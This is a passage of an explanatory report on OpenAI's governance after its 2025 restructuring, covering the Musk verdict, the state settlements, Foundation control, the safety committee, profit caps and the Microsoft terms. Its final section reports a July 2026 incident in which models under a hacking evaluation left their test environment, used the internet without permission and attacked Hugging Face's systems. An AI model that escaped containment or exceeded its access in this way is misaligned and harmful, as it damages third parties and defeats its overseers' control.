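The court did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached one. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and told reporters it established that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Savitt was right that lateness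 is a real defence, especially if, as he argued, Musk had held the claim back to use against a competitor.

The ruling removed the danger that a court would undo the restructuring before OpenAI could sell shares to the public. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. The judge suggested he would find it difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if he won the appeal, he would have to persuade a court that he had sued in time before it could consider the charitable trust question.

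## What does the October 2025 settlement require, and who can enforce it?

With Musk's claims dismissed, the main legal limits on OpenAI are those two state attorneys general negotiated before the restructuring closed. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with conditions. Both offices agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's promises.

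A clause-by-clause comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026) shows that most of the terms appear in both documents. Much of the detail is in other documents. The company's certificate of incorporation is public, but three others are not: the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and the agreement on resources for the nonprofit.

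### Control through Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a class of shares that only it holds. While it keeps this stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them. Fried and Reiter note that a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in any election of directors.

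Those votes do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the board. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations.

The company's board, not the Foundation, now makes the business decisions, but the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

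- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- issue or create other shares that can vote for directors, apart from some exceptions for Class B shares, such as those used in acquisitions
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

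The Foundation's veto over changes to the mission article is especially useful because that article also contains the rule on safety decisions, described below. Investors and company directors can't delete the rule without the Foundation's consent.

None of these vetoes covers ordinary business. If the Foundation objects to a product, a price or a contract, it has to act through the SSC or replace the directors.

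The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research, models and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the Foundation wanted engineers to check the company's models and its board judged the request reasonable, the company would have to provide them even if it objected to the cost.

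### Who else can remove a director?

The Foundation "can replace directors at any time", as OpenAI tells the public, but other shareholders can remove directors too. The California memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Under the company's certificate, the holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which is up to three directors on a board of nine.

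This is why Not for Private Gain, in its November 2025 statement, calls the Foundation's power to fire directors "non-exclusive". It worries that investors could remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the investors' power has "little bite", because a two-thirds vote is hard to get and the Foundation could immediately appoint another director of its choice.

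The shareholdings at closing support Fried and Reiter. Microsoft had about 27 percent of the company, and other investors and employees had 47 percent. If votes matched those stakes, Microsoft held more than a third of the votes outside the Foundation, and removing a director would have required its votes plus those of some other investors or employees. Later share sales will have changed these figures. A director might still be more cautious about opposing investors who could dismiss them publicly, even if the Foundation would choose the replacement.

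Firing the chief executive also became harder. In 2023 it took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, it takes two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article describes an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. The company's board has eight nonemployee directors, so removing Altman would take six votes, and three directors could block it.

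The new bylaw does have one advantage for a board that wants to act: it takes the vote away from executives, who held three of the six seats in 2023. Under this rule, the three outside directors could have fired Altman without Ilya Sutskever. The Foundation can also get around the bylaw by replacing the company's directors, though that would be much more drastic than dismissing one executive.

### The safety rule

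Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance several interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires that the board "must solely consider the Mission", not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. Directors who follow this rule do not breach their duties to investors and cannot be held liable for following it.

Not for Private Gain objected in May 2025 that if the nonprofit fired directors, their replacements would have the same duty to consider profit. The settlement removes that duty on safety matters, which answers much of the objection.

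The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company and the Foundation must also have a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be someone who does not sit on the company's board.

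Few AI companies have put such a power in writing. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does not have to make every release decision, however. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can overrule that decision, but only if it has enough information to see a reason to do so.

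### What counts as a safety issue?

The certificate does not define "safety and security". The memorandum partly defines the term by including all actions and decisions that SSC members take in that role, so a disputed issue may count as safety only once the committee has taken it up.

Whether to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is obviously a safety issue, but many other decisions are harder to classify, such as moving computing power from safety research to a new product or lobbying against a law that would require more testing. The classification matters because directors cannot consider profit at all when deciding safety issues, but can give it a great deal of weight in other decisions. Not for Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, and its 2026 update raises the question of whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's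 contract with the Pentagon.

Fried and Reiter draw the opposite conclusion from the same vague wording. They think so many AI projects involve some safety question that the committee could veto a wide range of the company's decisions. Both readings fit the text, and the company's own directors and lawyers will usually be the first to decide which one applies.

The protection from liability favours caution, because it gives directors a strong defence against investors if they treat too many decisions as safety issues. It does much less to force a reluctant board to be careful, since directors who treat too few decisions as safety issues have to worry only about the Foundation and the attorneys general. OpenAI could settle part of this uncertainty by publishing its contract with the SSC.

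Directors decide everything outside the safety rule under the ordinary balance. If someone sues over how they struck that balance, directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest win unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. Fried and Reiter give the example of a board that gives profit only a fifth of the weight in its decision, but the law would equally allow a board to give it most of the weight.

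OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, announced in January 2026, illustrates the change. Under the 2019 rules, the directors would have had to ask whether advertising served the mission. They might well have approved it, because the revenue pays for research. The 2025 rules allow them to approve it solely because it benefits shareholders, if advertising is not a safety issue.

### The three structures compared

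| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board managed the company | The company would run itself, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can veto major changes; the company's board runs the business |
| Directors' duties | Mission first in every decision | Balance profit, affected people and public benefit | Mission only on safety and security; the same balance as in the 2024 plan on everything else |
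| Removal of directors | A majority of the nonprofit's board | A vote of shareholders, by default | The Foundation at any time; two-thirds of other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the board in a year |
| Safety authority | The nonprofit's board, with the SSC as one of its committees from 2024 | No special role for the nonprofit | The SSC, within the Foundation, can require safeguards or halt a release |

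Not for Private Gain describes the result as a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control. Fried and Reiter consider the 2019 and 2025 structures very similar, apart from the profit cap.

Fried and Reiter disagree with *Not for Private Gain* mainly because they address different questions. Fried and Reiter ask whether investors can stop the directors from sacrificing profit, and investors mostly cannot under either structure. *Not for Private Gain* addresses whether the directors have to put the mission first. In 2019 they always had to, and now they have to only on safety and security. So the directors are still mostly free to protect the mission, but much of their obligation to do so is gone.

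The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI, which Not for Private Gain calls "a poignant loss". Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access through 2032 to all of OpenAI's models, including any human-level system. The Foundation could still try to keep AGI off the market, but it would need to have a safety reason or replace the company's board.

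Some critics think the Foundation's legal powers hardly matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 firing was an attempt to use that control, though it failed. Weissman is objecting to how the board behaves, which a certificate of incorporation can't determine.

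### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its filing for 2024 leaves out "safely". The omission does not change the directors' duties, because the certificates of incorporation set those duties.

The nonprofit's stated purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, already lacked the word "safely" when Not for Private Gain quoted it in April 2025. The settlement left the nonprofit's mission unchanged and required the company to adopt the same one.

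The company's certificate does include the word "safely", but in a weaker place. It defines the Mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by doing or funding AI research. The next sentence adds that the company "may also" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology". The company is therefore allowed to support safe development, but the defined Mission doesn't include it. The summary in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including safe development and distribution, without this distinction.

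The practical difference is probably small. The certificate has its own rule for safety decisions, and an AI system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. The change in the tax filing may show how OpenAI prefers to describe itself, but it did not weaken a legal limit.

The settlement also requires the company to publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not for Private Gain thinks it does not legally bind the company. In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and still included the promise.

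### Could the Foundation give up control?

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides "whether to relinquish the Class N Common Stock, if ever." The Foundation has the power to appoint directors and all six vetoes only while it holds those shares, so the board could end these powers with one decision. The safety rule would remain in the company's certificate, but the Foundation could no longer block an amendment to it.

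The Foundation's directors still have a charity's duties. On the critics' reading of *Oberly v. Kirby*, giving up control might therefore be unlawful even at a fair price.

The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in Class N rights. The same notice is required before either headquarters moves out of the state. The notice clause does not explicitly mention giving up the shares, but that would presumably count as a change of control. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

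The 21-day notice period gives California's attorney general time to act, but no veto. If the attorney general objects, the office has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The period does not begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

The settlement has weaker safeguards against smaller changes. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but the clause does not say how far in advance. It only has to provide amendments to the committee's contract "promptly". The attorney general could therefore learn of a gradual weakening of the contract after it had taken effect.

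### Who can go to court?

OpenAI's Charter states that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). The Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Because humanity cannot sue, Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by a state of about a million people, acts on the beneficiaries' behalf.

Both attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect the charity's purpose. In principle, they could intervene if the directors kept a reckless company board in place, or if the SSC approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The attorneys general would have to prove a breach of duty, which is difficult when a judgment about risk is uncertain and the directors can say they relied on experts.

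The written terms let California bring a more specific case. If OpenAI never published an annual report on its progress toward the mission, for instance, the attorney general could sue without having to prove that anyone used bad judgment. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent. But because the memorandum is a contract and not a court order, if OpenAI broke it, California would have to sue and win before a judge could order OpenAI to comply.

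California's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had hidden something important, the state could reopen the matter, but undoing a restructuring after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars would be much harder than blocking it beforehand.

Members of the public, such as a safety group or a worried customer, cannot ask the court to enforce the memorandum, because its terms apply only to its two parties. They can only press the attorneys general to act. A Foundation director could probably sue colleagues who betrayed the charity's purpose, which is one reason the Foundation-only directors matter.

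Shareholders can sue the company's directors over how they balance profit and public benefit, but they have little reason to do so on the public's behalf. While the company is unlisted, a shareholder or group needs at least 2 percent of the shares to sue, a stake worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. The court would apply the same lenient test to the directors' judgment. Even if the shareholders won, directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages, as Fried and Reiter explain. The Foundation has a large enough stake to sue, but it could more easily replace the directors.

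California's most serious legal action against OpenAI so far does not depend on the settlement. By mid-November 2026 the state had sued the Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Its cover cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. The memorandum does not prevent the state from bringing cases like this. The state probably chose the unfair competition law partly because it provides for civil penalties and does not require the state to prove what "safety and security" means in a private contract.

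### What the state can see

In Rasmussen's terms, the settlement moved part of the constraint up a level, from the company's board to the state. A clear advantage is that the state is less exposed to the pressure that made the board give way in 2023, when employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. Employees cannot force an attorney general's decision by threatening to quit OpenAI, and neither Jennings nor California's Rob Bonta depends on OpenAI's investors to keep working.

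The state's reach is now narrower in one respect. Charity law could apply to almost any decision when the nonprofit managed the whole business, but now it applies to the Foundation's use of its remaining powers. Not for Private Gain suggests that oversight may still increase in practice, because the attorneys general previously had a general power they could choose to exercise, and now they have specific terms to check and regular meetings to attend.

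Senior people from the company must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. The meetings provide some oversight, but a company can train, test and release a model between two of them. Rasmussen warned that control can be no better than the information it relies on, and here most of that information comes from OpenAI.

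The attorneys general can get expert help to review a big transaction, as Delaware did when it hired its own lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis for the restructuring. But the Foundation has to pay for California's experts only when a transaction needs the 21-day notice. California would have to find and pay for its own experts to judge a model release, which is the decision the safety rule is mainly about.

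Rasmussen also noted that each level is under its own pressures, and one of them is plain in the memorandum. It credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of economic benefit to California, and OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep both headquarters in the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment among the state's gains, together with safety and the proper use of charitable assets. A future attorney general might hesitate if OpenAI threatened to leave, though this does not mean Bonta would trade safety for jobs, and the state has since sued.

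Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) argues that voluntary promises give way under commercial pressure, and that rules about finished products come too late to affect decisions about research. It suggests mandatory safety boards with independent experts, observers appointed by a regulator, or "golden shares" that would give public authorities a direct say. The settlement partly meets these proposals. OpenAI has legal obligations and a special share that controls the board, but the people who hold the share and sit on the safety committee choose their own successors.

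### What a stock market listing could change

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because Class N votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares exist. If the shares sold to the public could vote for directors, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to issue them.

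Investors or their advisers might ask for weaker Class N rights as part of the deal. This risk is plausible because OpenAI accepted funding in 2024 and 2025 that came with deadlines for restructuring. A material cut in those rights would trigger the 21-day notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would both survive a listing.

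Anthropic's listing in November 2026 suggests that investors will accept limits like these. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust kept the power to appoint four of the seven directors, and public investors bought the shares anyway. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that it had to give up the Foundation's control to sell stock.

A stock market listing could also reveal more about OpenAI's structure, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose who controls it and what risks it faces. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to require OpenAI to fully disclose its governance risks. Bracy complains that the commission has meanwhile proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most highly valued listings.

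Listing would also make lawsuits easier. A shareholder in a listed PBC needs only $2 million of stock to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. For a company worth $1 trillion, the 2 percent rule would have required $20 billion. Many more profit-minded investors could then challenge the directors for being too cautious, although not over safety decisions that follow the certificate. A charity or a wealthy critic could also buy enough stock to argue that the directors had neglected the public. For the first time, someone other than a large investor or a public official could bring such a case, though the lenient legal test would still apply.

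## What did ending the profit cap change?

The recapitalization replaced capped claims on OpenAI's profits with a single kind of ordinary stock that has no limit on returns. A stock market listing is practical partly because OpenAI now has these shares to sell.

### Who owns what

At closing, the Foundation's 26 percent of the company was worth roughly $130 billion and Microsoft's 27 percent roughly $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the rest. These percentages shrink when the company sells new shares. OpenAI (2025) reported in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent without the latest funding rounds.

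The Foundation gained a much larger claim on ordinary profits but gave up its exclusive right to profits above the caps. Not for Private Gain notes that press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's direct stake at about 2 percent.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to get more shares later. It pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that mark when the warrant expires. OpenAI has not said how many shares that would be, so investors cannot work out how much the warrant would dilute their stakes, as the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) points out.

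At the end of 2025 the Foundation had assets of about $167 billion, more than any other US charity. The New York Times took the figure from a tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The stake's value has probably grown since. By June 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at that price, though new shares will have reduced the percentage.

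The Foundation's spending is still small by comparison. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, although it held the new stake for only the last two months of that year. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. OpenAI had promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable.

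### A worked example

Suppose that all the investors' caps add up to a single limit, C, and that the company eventually distributes a total of D to everyone with a claim on it. Under the cap, the nonprofit receives nothing until D exceeds C, and then receives D minus C. Under the new terms it receives 0.26D from the first dollar. With C at $1 trillion, the results are:

| Total distributed | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share now |
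|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation receives the same amount under both arrangements when D minus C equals 0.26D, or when D is about 1.35 times C. If D is lower than that, the Foundation receives more under the current arrangement, and if D is higher, it would have received more under the cap.

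So the comparison depends heavily on C, which OpenAI has never disclosed. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, considers too low. With Levine's figure, the two arrangements would pay the nonprofit the same amount if total distributions were about $368 billion. If they were $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion under the cap, compared with $130 billion now.

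If the caps were to rise by 20 percent a year, as The Economist reported, a $1 trillion limit would pass $6 trillion within ten years, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from a $5 trillion distribution. On those terms, the cap was already set to become much weaker before anyone proposed abolishing it.

The example leaves out several other details. There were many caps, and Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently", so some investors may have had no cap by May 2025. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees would be paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit would receive the surplus only after the caps were exhausted. Under the new terms, dilution will reduce the 26 percent stake, while the warrant could add to it. The example also omits the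 nonprofit's old 2 percent stake.

### Was it a fair exchange?

Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. He argues that OpenAI was always a bet on extreme success, so most of its potential profit lies in futures where profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit would have received the most under the cap in those futures.

As a rough test, suppose the only possible totals in the example are $500 billion and $5 trillion. With a $1 trillion limit, the cap has the higher expected value for the nonprofit if the chance of the larger total is above about 4.6 percent, or one in 22. Many investors in OpenAI would probably put the chance higher. But the answer changes if the limit rises every year, and Not for Private Gain says a full assessment is impossible without the terms of the caps and the warrant.

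OpenAI's board approved the exchange unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million. At the Musk trial, Satya Nadella said he was not aware of it having any full-time employees before March 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. A right to trillions of dollars after AGI would not have paid for any safety researchers beforehand. With its own money, the nonprofit can in principle hire people who do not depend on the company.

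That argument supports giving the nonprofit shares, but not releasing earlier investors from limits they had accepted. Mowshowitz grants that new investors might have insisted on uncapped stock, but the earlier investors had already invested.

In May 2025, Altman told employees that capped profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Yet if competition keeps profits below the cap, the cap costs investors nothing, so there is little reason to remove it.

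Some investors may have been close to their profit caps. JBizNews reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. If that was close to Microsoft's cap, its stake was worth more on paper by October 2025 than it could have collected under the cap.

### What happened to investors' incentives

In the example, investors used to keep every extra dollar of profit up to $1 trillion and nothing beyond that. Now they keep 74 cents of each dollar at every level. Ending the cap therefore restored their financial interest in profits above $1 trillion, but gave them no new reason to press for profits below it.

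Most of the pressure on OpenAI is ordinary commercial pressure. PitchBook expects the company's commitments to buy computing power to rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, when it projects revenue of only about $62 billion. Those bills give executives the same reason to release products quickly whether or not investors' profits are capped. Ordinary shares may have added to the pressure indirectly, by making it easier to raise money for such large commitments.

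Musk made a similar point about high caps in court. He had testified earlier that a capped OpenAI would not have broken its agreements. When asked about this, he said it depended on the cap, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit" (Fortune, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, but he had a point as far as ordinary commercial pressure goes.

The loss of the cap is more serious if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. A company close to building AGI might have to choose between waiting for better safeguards and earning more money than any business in history. Without the cap, shareholders would lose money by waiting, however much they had already made.

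### The Foundation as a shareholder

The nonprofit's incentives changed more than the investors', at least at ordinary levels of profit. In the example, it used to get nothing from an extra dollar of profit below the cap, and it now gets 26 cents. The nonprofit, which can halt a release, therefore has a large and immediate stake in the company's share price.

If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stopped an important model and the share price fell by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the equity it held at the end of 2025. That is more than 300 times what it gave away that year. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they would have less to spend on curing diseases and could sincerely see that as a loss to humanity.

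The warrant makes this worse in one way. *Not for Private Gain* warns that it could lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution and bias the SSC's decisions. Speed alone should not help much, because OpenAI says the payout depends only on the share price at the end of the 15 years. But the warrant rewards risk-taking. If a safe strategy were certain to multiply the share price by nine, the warrant would pay nothing. A risky strategy with an even chance of multiplying it by 15 or by three has the same average result, but gives the Foundation a 50% chance of a payout. *Amoral Drift* attributes the same incentive to employees with shares.

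The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap would also have paid out only after extraordinary success. But that money was a remote prospect, and the nonprofit had no large grant programme that depended on it.

OpenAI sees the link as an advantage. It says the new structure ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together", and Taylor argues that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for philanthropy. At the trial, he said that access to a broad range of investment "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time", according to California Insider.

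The Foundation's mission and OpenAI's share price often favor the same decisions. A useful medical product can help patients and raise the share price, and a public safety failure can hurt both. A shareholder with $140 billion in one company also has good reason to fear a disaster that would ruin it. But a safety veto is needed only when the mission and the share price conflict, as when a release would make money while putting most of the risk on people outside the company. In that case, the Foundation's new wealth gives it a reason to approve the release.

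The settlement's rule that safety decisions may consider only the mission gives some protection, because it excludes the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. A director who voted for a release to protect the Foundation's grants would therefore be breaking the rule, though this would be very hard to prove. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the California memorandum, the SSC also cannot consider competitive pressure or market timing.

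The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and putting the money elsewhere. Its Class N votes are separate from those shares, so it would give up some future profit but no control. A public listing would make such sales much easier.

### The new terms with Microsoft

The October 2025 deal also changed the AGI clause. Under the old clause, the nonprofit's board could have put AGI outside Microsoft's licence by declaring that it had been achieved. Fortune (2025) describes this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Transformer noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

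Much less now depended on a declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would end the exclusivity of those rights, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue (reportedly about 20 percent), and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. The panel that would verify a declaration therefore mainly protected Microsoft from an early one made to save money. It had no say over whether AGI was safe to sell or should be sold at all.

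Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The original clause was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of one large corporation, so this new freedom was a considerable change of purpose.

The panel did not last long. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but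 is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

*OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, by Muppidi and Holmes, reports that OpenAI might have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its revenue goals, and that the amendment cut that amount by $97 billion. The amendment capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft six months after OpenAI removed the cap on Microsoft's returns as a shareholder.

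One benefit of the amendment is that OpenAI no longer has a financial incentive to declare AGI. Under the October terms, declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI about a fifth of its revenue, so outsiders would have had reason to distrust any declaration it made. But Microsoft would no longer lose anything if the nonprofit's board declared AGI.

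## Has the nonprofit used its safety powers since the restructuring?

The Foundation's most direct power over the company is to halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee's chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance, though it is unclear whether either request came after the October 2025 restructuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. There is no public evidence that the committee took part in the decisions that led up to the break-in or knew of the warning signs.

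### How the committee changed

The board created the SSC on May 28, 2024, shortly after OpenAI began training a new frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Altman and people who worked under him therefore held six of the nine original seats on a committee that was supposed to examine management.

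The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, which led to a change in its own membership. In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employees all left, TIME reported. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee could also, "along with the full board", delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

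The 2025 settlement kept most of this arrangement. It requires the committee's powers to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". But Not for Private Gain points out that the September 2024 document that apparently describes that practice is not public. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, while Kolter and the committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, do not. All the members are part-time.

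### Two requests for delay

Stokel-Walker explains that the SSC comes last in a release decision, after the internal Safety Advisory Group and Altman or his designate. By then the company has paid to train the model and probably planned the launch, so a delay can be expensive.

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. He said that many other times the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback.

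This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee is active, because it comes from the person most likely to know. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the testimony encouraging and cited it in rating OpenAI "compliant" with the term that lets the committee require safeguards.

But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The dates matter because Kolter had been chair since September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring. If both formal requests came before the restructuring, they are evidence that the committee worked under the old structure, but little evidence about the new one.

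The length of the delays matters just as much. Waiting a few days for a test result would barely affect OpenAI, while a two-month delay during a rival's launch could hurt it badly. The lack of pushback might mean management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for things management could easily grant. The 2023 board also had little trouble with its legal powers until it tried to use the most disruptive one, firing the CEO. Nothing public indicates that the SSC has yet insisted on something management strongly opposed.

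The informal delays may be the more useful part of Kolter's testimony. A director can ask for another test result without accusing anyone, and a company that wants to launch has good reason to answer quickly. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors mostly had to rely on what executives chose to tell them. But the committee has this leverage only when a launch is pending. If a model is still in testing, or if OpenAI never plans to release it, management isn't waiting for the committee's answer.

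### The Hugging Face incident

The main model in the July 2026 incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards turned off to measure the most they could do. The models left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified.

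What OpenAI's staff saw and decided beforehand matters most for the question of oversight. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and its shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
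| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required" |
| July 5 | Responders found that an internal service had been under an intruder's control | They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found |
| July 7 | | Evaluations resumed |
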